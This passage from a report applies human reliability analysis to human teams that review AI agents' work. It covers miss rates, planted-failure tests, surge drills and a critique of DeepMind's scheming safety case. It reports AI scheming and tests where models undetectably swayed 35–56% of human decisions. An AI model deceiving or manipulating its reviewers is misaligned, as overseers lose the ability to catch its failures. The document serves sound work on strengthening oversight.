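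There is stronger support for using the methods to find out how people might fail. Analysts who described in detail how a crew could go wrong often anticipated what the crews did, and plant experts could use those descriptions to prevent errors. The same analysts did not necessarily give more accurate probabilities. A plant can therefore act on a good description of a likely mistake without trusting its estimated probability, but someone who has to show that the plant meets a risk limit still needs a reliable estimate.

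Another objection is that these methods treat error as a property of the person. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making*, argue that the label "human error" tends to hide deeper causes in the system. The burst-tube results illustrate their point. The same crews did the same task in both versions, but half of them failed when the radiation readings were missing.

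Performance shaping factors are meant to account for conditions such as missing or misleading displays, but they can do so only if the analyst foresees the faulty display. An analyst who assumes the instruments work will attribute too much of the outcome to the crew.

Critics also say the methods multiply factors as if they were independent. At Halden, the definitions of the factors often overlapped, so an analyst could count the same difficulty twice. Analysts also left out relevant factors that their method didn't cover. Poor choices of factors made some estimates too high and others too low, so dividing every estimate by the same number wouldn't correct them.

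The methods also represent teams poorly. Crews at Halden differed in how they communicated, how urgently they acted and how willing they were to go beyond the written procedure. Most methods assume a typical crew, although ATHEANA and MERMOS, a French method, can account for these differences.

An average failure rate can hide differences between crews. If half of all crews fail a task, each crew might fail half the time, or half the crews might always fail while the others always succeed. Retraining the weaker crews would solve the problem in the second case but not in the first. Each Halden crew faced each version of an emergency only once, so the results are consistent with either case.

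### Can simulated crews test the estimates?

Language models could simulate many more crews than researchers can recruit. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate three operators of different rank in the Three Mile Island accident and in the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. In each round, the software added events from the historical timeline, and the simulated operators then spoke in order of rank. Another instance of the model scored the team's behavior from the finished conversation.

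A run passed if it matched the historical record on four measures, including how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how often members suppressed their concerns. Ten of 23 usable runs passed for Three Mile Island and 10 of 19 for Chernobyl. In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the crew took an average of 135 minutes to reach the right diagnosis, close to the researchers' figure of 138 minutes for the real crew.

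The match is less impressive than it looks, because the software steered the simulated crews towards the historical record. After each round, a hidden moderator compared what the operators had said with that record and privately corrected any who were about to solve the problem too early or challenge a superior too boldly. In trial runs without the moderator, the simulated crews reached the right diagnosis or began to recover much earlier than the real ones had.

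Xiao, Tong and colleagues compare the moderator to the institutional pressures that real operators face. But the moderator knows how the accident will end, unlike the people who put pressure on real operators. The model's training data may also have included accounts of both accidents, which could explain why it solved them so quickly when nobody interfered.

The simulated crews were also too much alike. In all 23 usable Three Mile Island runs, diagnosis took 130 to 140 minutes, and in every usable run of either accident, the model scored the suppression of concerns at 100%. At Halden, real crews handled the same emergency in noticeably different ways. Every failed run failed only on the share of wrong procedural decisions, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers attribute this to unreliable scoring, so they believe the pass rates understate the simulation's realism. But the operators'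 assigned roles and the moderator had the most control over the measures that matched history so consistently.

Both test cases were disasters, so a simulation in which every crew failed could do well. A fairer test would use emergencies from a new simulator study with unpublished results and switch off the moderator. It would then compare how often simulated and real crews fail in easy and hard versions of each emergency. Without such a test, agreement between a simulated crew and an analyst's estimate would not show that either matches what real crews do.

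## How can the reliability of an AI oversight team be estimated and tested?

An organisation can estimate its oversight team's reliability from the share of failures that nobody reviews in time, the share that each reviewer misses, and how strongly the reviewers' misses are correlated. It can check the estimate by planting known failures in the team's work, as airports do with images of fake weapons. But the result will be a poor guide to the team's reliability during a surge unless some of the planted failures arrive during one, or during a realistic drill.

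Researchers have applied human reliability analysis to people who supervise autonomous ships, driverless cars and automated plants. One small simulator experiment measured how people performed, but most of the other numbers come from handbooks or expert judgment. None of the numbers are for a team that reviews the work of AI agents.

### Ships, planes and process plants

An autonomous ship needs people on shore who can take over when it gets into difficulty. In *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations*, Cheng, Veitch and colleagues (2024) asked people to supervise a simulated passenger ferry on a canal. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of another. If the operator didn't notice and take over, the ferry and the second boat collided.

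Operators who had 60 seconds always took over before the collision. Among those who had only 20 seconds, success depended on the complexity of the task and on whether they received a warning beforehand:

| Operators who took over in time, with 20 seconds | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task | 100% | 75% |
| Complex task | 75% | 0% |

Cheng and colleagues used these results in a Bayesian network to estimate a 31% chance of a failed takeover for complex tasks. That figure averages no failures with 60 seconds to take over and about 63% with 20 seconds, so it would apply only to a control centre with the same mix of deadlines and warnings as the experiment. The percentages also come from a small dataset, as the researchers acknowledge.

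Other estimates for ships depend more on judgment. *A hybrid human reliability analysis approach* combines CREAM with expert opinion and estimates a remote operator's reliability at 0.888, or about one failure in nine. The ferry results suggest that a single figure like this could be far too high or too low for a particular emergency. *Prediction Model of Human Error Probability in Autonomous Cargo Ships* adapts THERP's event tree to shore staff who handle emergencies. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) notes that few hazard studies of automated ships consider the control centre.

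For process plants, Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, estimated the chance that automatic controls and human operators all fail. The example was a tank that could explode if its pressure rose too high. It had four layers of protection: automatic control, an operator who responds to alarms, an automatic safety system and manual shutdown. Multiplying their failure probabilities as if they were independent gave

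0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 10 million

A Bayesian network that linked the causes of failure gave a probability of between 76 and 1,100 in 10 million. Dependence can't explain all of the difference from the simpler calculation, because Wen also used different inputs. For example, a single sensor had at least a 10% chance of failing in the network, whereas the simpler calculation gave the whole automatic control layer a 1% chance. The inputs came from equipment handbooks, the data behind IDHEAS and expert judgment. Wen counts conventional control systems as AI and leaves out controllers that use machine learning.

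Jafarli and Al-Douri, in *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents*, studied the 2019 crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, in which a faulty sensor caused the plane's software to push the nose down repeatedly. Using a newer method called Phoenix, they estimated that high stress and poor attention raised the chance of one error in holding the control column from 0.00029 to 0.0008.

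The highest estimate was for adjusting the tail by hand with a wheel. The crew had left the automatic throttle on, and at the resulting speed the wheel was too hard to turn. The earlier error made a later task nearly impossible, and multiplying separate error rates would not capture that dependence. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave failures of the AI itself to future work, so their analysis doesn't estimate how often software and crew fail together.

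### Driverless cars and general frameworks

Research on remote operators of driverless cars has mostly identified what to measure. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) adapts performance shaping factors from control rooms and adds others, such as network delays and the number of vehicles per operator. It also proposes factors for the vehicle, including how widely its developer has tested it. It doesn't attach error probabilities to these factors, but an organisation could record the factors when it tests its own team.

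*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) offers a more general framework that treats human oversight as part of what an AI system has to do. If a reviewer approves a harmful action, the whole system has failed, even if the model performed as expected. The framework uses engineering methods such as accelerated testing, in which engineers run a component under harsher conditions than usual to see how it fails. A surge drill would similarly test how an oversight team fails under an unusually heavy workload.

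The main obstacle to estimating a team's reliability is a lack of data, which Xiao and colleagues list among the unsolved problems of human reliability analysis. They also point out that its methods concentrate on errors and often overlook people's ability to adapt. The methods could therefore underestimate the reliability of a team that finds a new way to cope, such as answering many similar requests at once.

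### A safety case that relied on human oversight

AI developers have started to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published one for the company's internal use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

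Part of their argument was that ordinary oversight prevents all but the stealthiest employees from doing severe harm. To do such harm under similar oversight, an AI system would need to be as stealthy as a highly skilled human, and tests suggested that the model wasn't.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett and colleagues (2026) found that the evidence did not justify the safety case's reliance on human oversight. The safety case left out who would review the AI's work, how quickly they could intervene, and how they could shut the AI down. Without these details, nobody can estimate how many failures would reach a reviewer in time.

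The reviewers also challenged the comparison with employees. Copies of the same model may all fail in the same way, and together they can produce more work than people can check. The people checking it may be tired of alerts, short of time or misled by the AI. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed 35% to 56% of human decisions without being detected.

An ordinary mistake, with no stealth involved, can cause severe harm before anyone stops it. Barrett and colleagues give the example of Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 when faulty software sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

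Their review shows that an important assumption lacked support, but it does not show that DeepMind's reviewers would have failed. The six reviewers had limited contact with the company and could not establish whether it had used the safety case in a real decision. DeepMind's researchers had themselves acknowledged several of the weaknesses. A developer could answer much of the criticism by describing its oversight in enough detail to calculate how many failures would get through.

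### A worked example

Suppose that two people review each action an AI system proposes, and that unreviewed actions go ahead. The share of failures that get through is

u + (1 − u) × p × d

Here u is the share of failures that nobody reaches in time, p is the share that the first reviewer misses, and d is the chance that the second reviewer misses a failure the first missed. The inputs below are invented for illustration, except d, which is calculated from p using THERP's dependence formulas.

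| | Normal day | Surge |
|---|---|---|
| Failures nobody reaches in time (u) | 0% | 40% |
| Failures the first reviewer misses (p) | 5% | 20% |
| Dependence between reviewers | Low | High |
| Chance that the second reviewer misses them too (d) | 9.75% | 60% |
| **Failures that get through** | **0.5%** | **47%** |

On the normal day, the team lets through a share of failures equal to 0.05 × 0.0975, or about 0.005. In the surge, the share is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6, or about 0.47. That is almost 100 times as large, although each reviewer's miss rate has only quadrupled.

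To find out which input matters most, we can change one at a time:

| Input changed | Normal day, with this input at its surge value | Surge, with this input at its normal value |
|---|---|---|
| Failures nobody reaches | 40% | 12% |
| Reviewers' miss rate | 4.8% | 42% |
| Dependence | 2.6% | 43% |

Failures that never reach a reviewer matter most by far, because even perfect reviewers would miss them. But if less than about 11% of failures went unreviewed, reviewers' mistakes would account for most of the failures that got through.

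The second review also becomes a poor use of time. If each review takes equally long, a team that can review 60% of cases twice could review all of them once. Each reviewer would still miss 20% of failures, so 20% would get through instead of 47%. On a normal day, though, removing the second review would raise the share that gets through from 0.5% to 5%.

Rare surges can still account for much of the total risk. If only 1% of a year's failures arrived during surges like this one, that 1% would make up about half of all the failures that got through.

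The miss rates may be too low, because people missed about half of an AI system's mistakes in several of the experiments described earlier. With a miss rate of 50% and the other inputs unchanged, 26% of failures would get through on a normal day and 63% in a surge. An organisation should therefore replace the invented inputs with measurements from its own team.

### Planting known failures

Airport security offers a model for such measurements. Some X-ray machines can insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The software records whether the screener reports it, then tells the screener that the threat was fictional. Real bombs are too rare to show how often screeners miss them, but planted images provide as many trials as the airport needs.

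Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, propose a similar measure for AI oversight, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. They are concerned about "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer formally approves the AI's work but lacks the time, evidence or authority to judge it. If reviewers approve almost everything, the AI may be very reliable or the reviewers may not be checking, and the measure would help to distinguish the two. Kasneci and Kasneci don't report a trial of it.

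Testers should plant a failure where a real one would start, such as in the agent's proposed action. If they put it directly on a reviewer's screen, they won't find out if the alert system loses, say, one failure in five. They should also record false alarms.

The number of trials determines how much a good result proves. If a team's true miss rate is m, the chance that it misses nothing in n independent trials is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

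upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of trials. One miss in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

A perfect score is hard to achieve even for a reliable team, because a team that misses 0.1% of failures on average would still miss at least one of 300 planted failures about a quarter of the time. But if people miss close to half of the failures, 100 trials are enough to estimate the miss rate to within about 10 percentage points.

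The trials also have to be independent and varied. If testers plant the same missing refund 300 times, they learn only whether reviewers can spot a missing refund. Frequent planting may also make reviewers more alert than usual. If an AI system fails once in 1,000 tasks and testers plant a failure in one task in 100, reviewers will see failures 11 times as often as they otherwise would. The result may not hold if the planting stops.

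### Why quiet days say little about a surge

If an organisation plants one failure a day for 300 days, and a surge occurs on one day in 100, only about three planted failures will arrive during a surge. Even if the team catches all three, its miss rate during surges could be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. A team that misses 47% of failures, as in the worked example, would catch all three about 15% of the time.

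The 1% upper bound from all 300 trials applies to an average day. It would greatly underestimate the risk if most real failures came in surges. Managers might also, understandably, stop planting failures when reviewers are overloaded, but that would remove the trials that could reveal the problem.

### Designing a surge drill

A drill can test the team under a surge of requests without waiting for a real surge. It should run on a copy of the system, so that a missed failure does no harm, while other staff handle the real work. Requests should arrive faster than the team can clear them, and many should share a cause, such as a faulty update. The failures should vary in difficulty, and some should be silent.

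To test whether two reviewers tend to miss the same failures, testers have to give both reviewers the same planted failures and record each person's decision separately. If the second reviewer saw only the cases the first had approved, testers could measure how often both missed a failure, but they couldn't compare this with the second reviewer's overall miss rate. The records should also separate failures nobody reviewed from those a reviewer saw and approved, because the remedies are different.

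Comparing a team's miss rate in a drill with its miss rate on a quiet day requires failures that are equally hard to spot. Otherwise, a higher miss rate in the drill might only mean that its failures were harder. Testers could write pairs of similar failures and choose at random which one in each pair goes into the drill and which into the quiet day's work.

Measuring how often two reviewers miss the same failure takes many trials. Suppose a drill contains 100 planted failures and its results closely match the worked example. Reviewers reach 60 of the failures, the first reviewer misses 12 of those, and the second misses 7 of the 12, or 58%. With only 12 cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to 85%, a range that includes the rates expected under both moderate dependence (31%) and high dependence (60%).

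Ten similar drills would narrow the range to roughly 50% to 67%, but only if their results were independent. The failures in one drill all share the same staff, cause and level of stress. Ten drills with different teams and causes would therefore reveal more than one drill with 1,000 planted failures.

Like a simulator, even an unannounced drill can't reproduce the fear of doing real harm. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of how the team would cope in a real emergency than a poor result, which is a clear warning.

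### Comparing the remedies

An organisation could test a remedy by using it in a random half of its drills. The research on AI oversight described here includes no such test, so the best available comparison combines the worked example with weaker evidence. In that example, 47% of failures get through during the surge when no remedy is used.

| Remedy | Failures that get through in the example | Evidence for the remedy |
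|---|---|---|
| Safe stopping: unreviewed actions don't go ahead | 7% | Queue calculations |
| Enough reserve staff to reach every case | 12% | Queue models |
| Fewer needless requests: a filter removes 40% of requests, all harmless | 12% | A simulation and one company's response to an incident |
| Blinded review that makes reviewers' misses independent | 42% | Laboratory experiments without a real AI system |
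| Varied tools that reduce or eliminate joint misses | 40–42% | Mathematics and one case of AI oversight |
| A surge alarm on its own | 47% | One small experiment with warnings |

Safe stopping has the largest effect in the example because it covers every failure that no reviewer reaches. The remaining 7% are failures that both reviewers checked but did not catch. However, the system would also block 40% of the harmless actions, and the calculation assumes that stopping is safe, whereas in San Francisco the stationary cars were the problem.

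Reserve staff avoid that cost if they arrive soon enough. If they joined halfway through the surge and halved the share of failures nobody reached, 30% would still get through. Sharing staff between regions may be cheaper than keeping a reserve in each. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (2024) models driverless cars in three counties and finds that one shared team needs fewer people than three separate teams to reach the same reliability. The saving grows with the required reliability, but it would shrink if all three counties had a surge at once.

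Filtering out needless requests, as Waymo did after the blackout, could work as well as adding staff and would tire reviewers less. In the worked example, if the filter wrongly removed 5% of the failures and let those actions go ahead, the share of failures that got through would rise from 12% to 16%. Testers should therefore plant some failures among the requests that the filter is likely to remove.

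Blinded review has the best experimental support, although the results were mixed. Expecting individual feedback also helped. In the example, blinding barely helps while 40% of failures never reach a reviewer. Once the system blocks unreviewed actions, making reviewers' misses independent would cut the share of failures that get through from 7% to 2.4%.

Varied tools could do even better, but the single example of the X-ray scientist doesn't show how often they would. An organisation could find out by running a drill in which some pairs of reviewers use the same tools and others use different ones, then counting the failures that both reviewers in a pair miss.

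A surge alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. In the ferry experiment, a warning helped operators who had 20 seconds to respond, but it concerned a single hazard, not an overloaded team. The alarm should also respond to more than one cause, unlike Waymo's alert for dark traffic lights. It could do this by tracking the share of requests that expire unanswered. In the worked example, the system could switch to safe stopping once that share reached 10%, just before the failures that reviewers never got to began to outnumber those they reviewed but missed.
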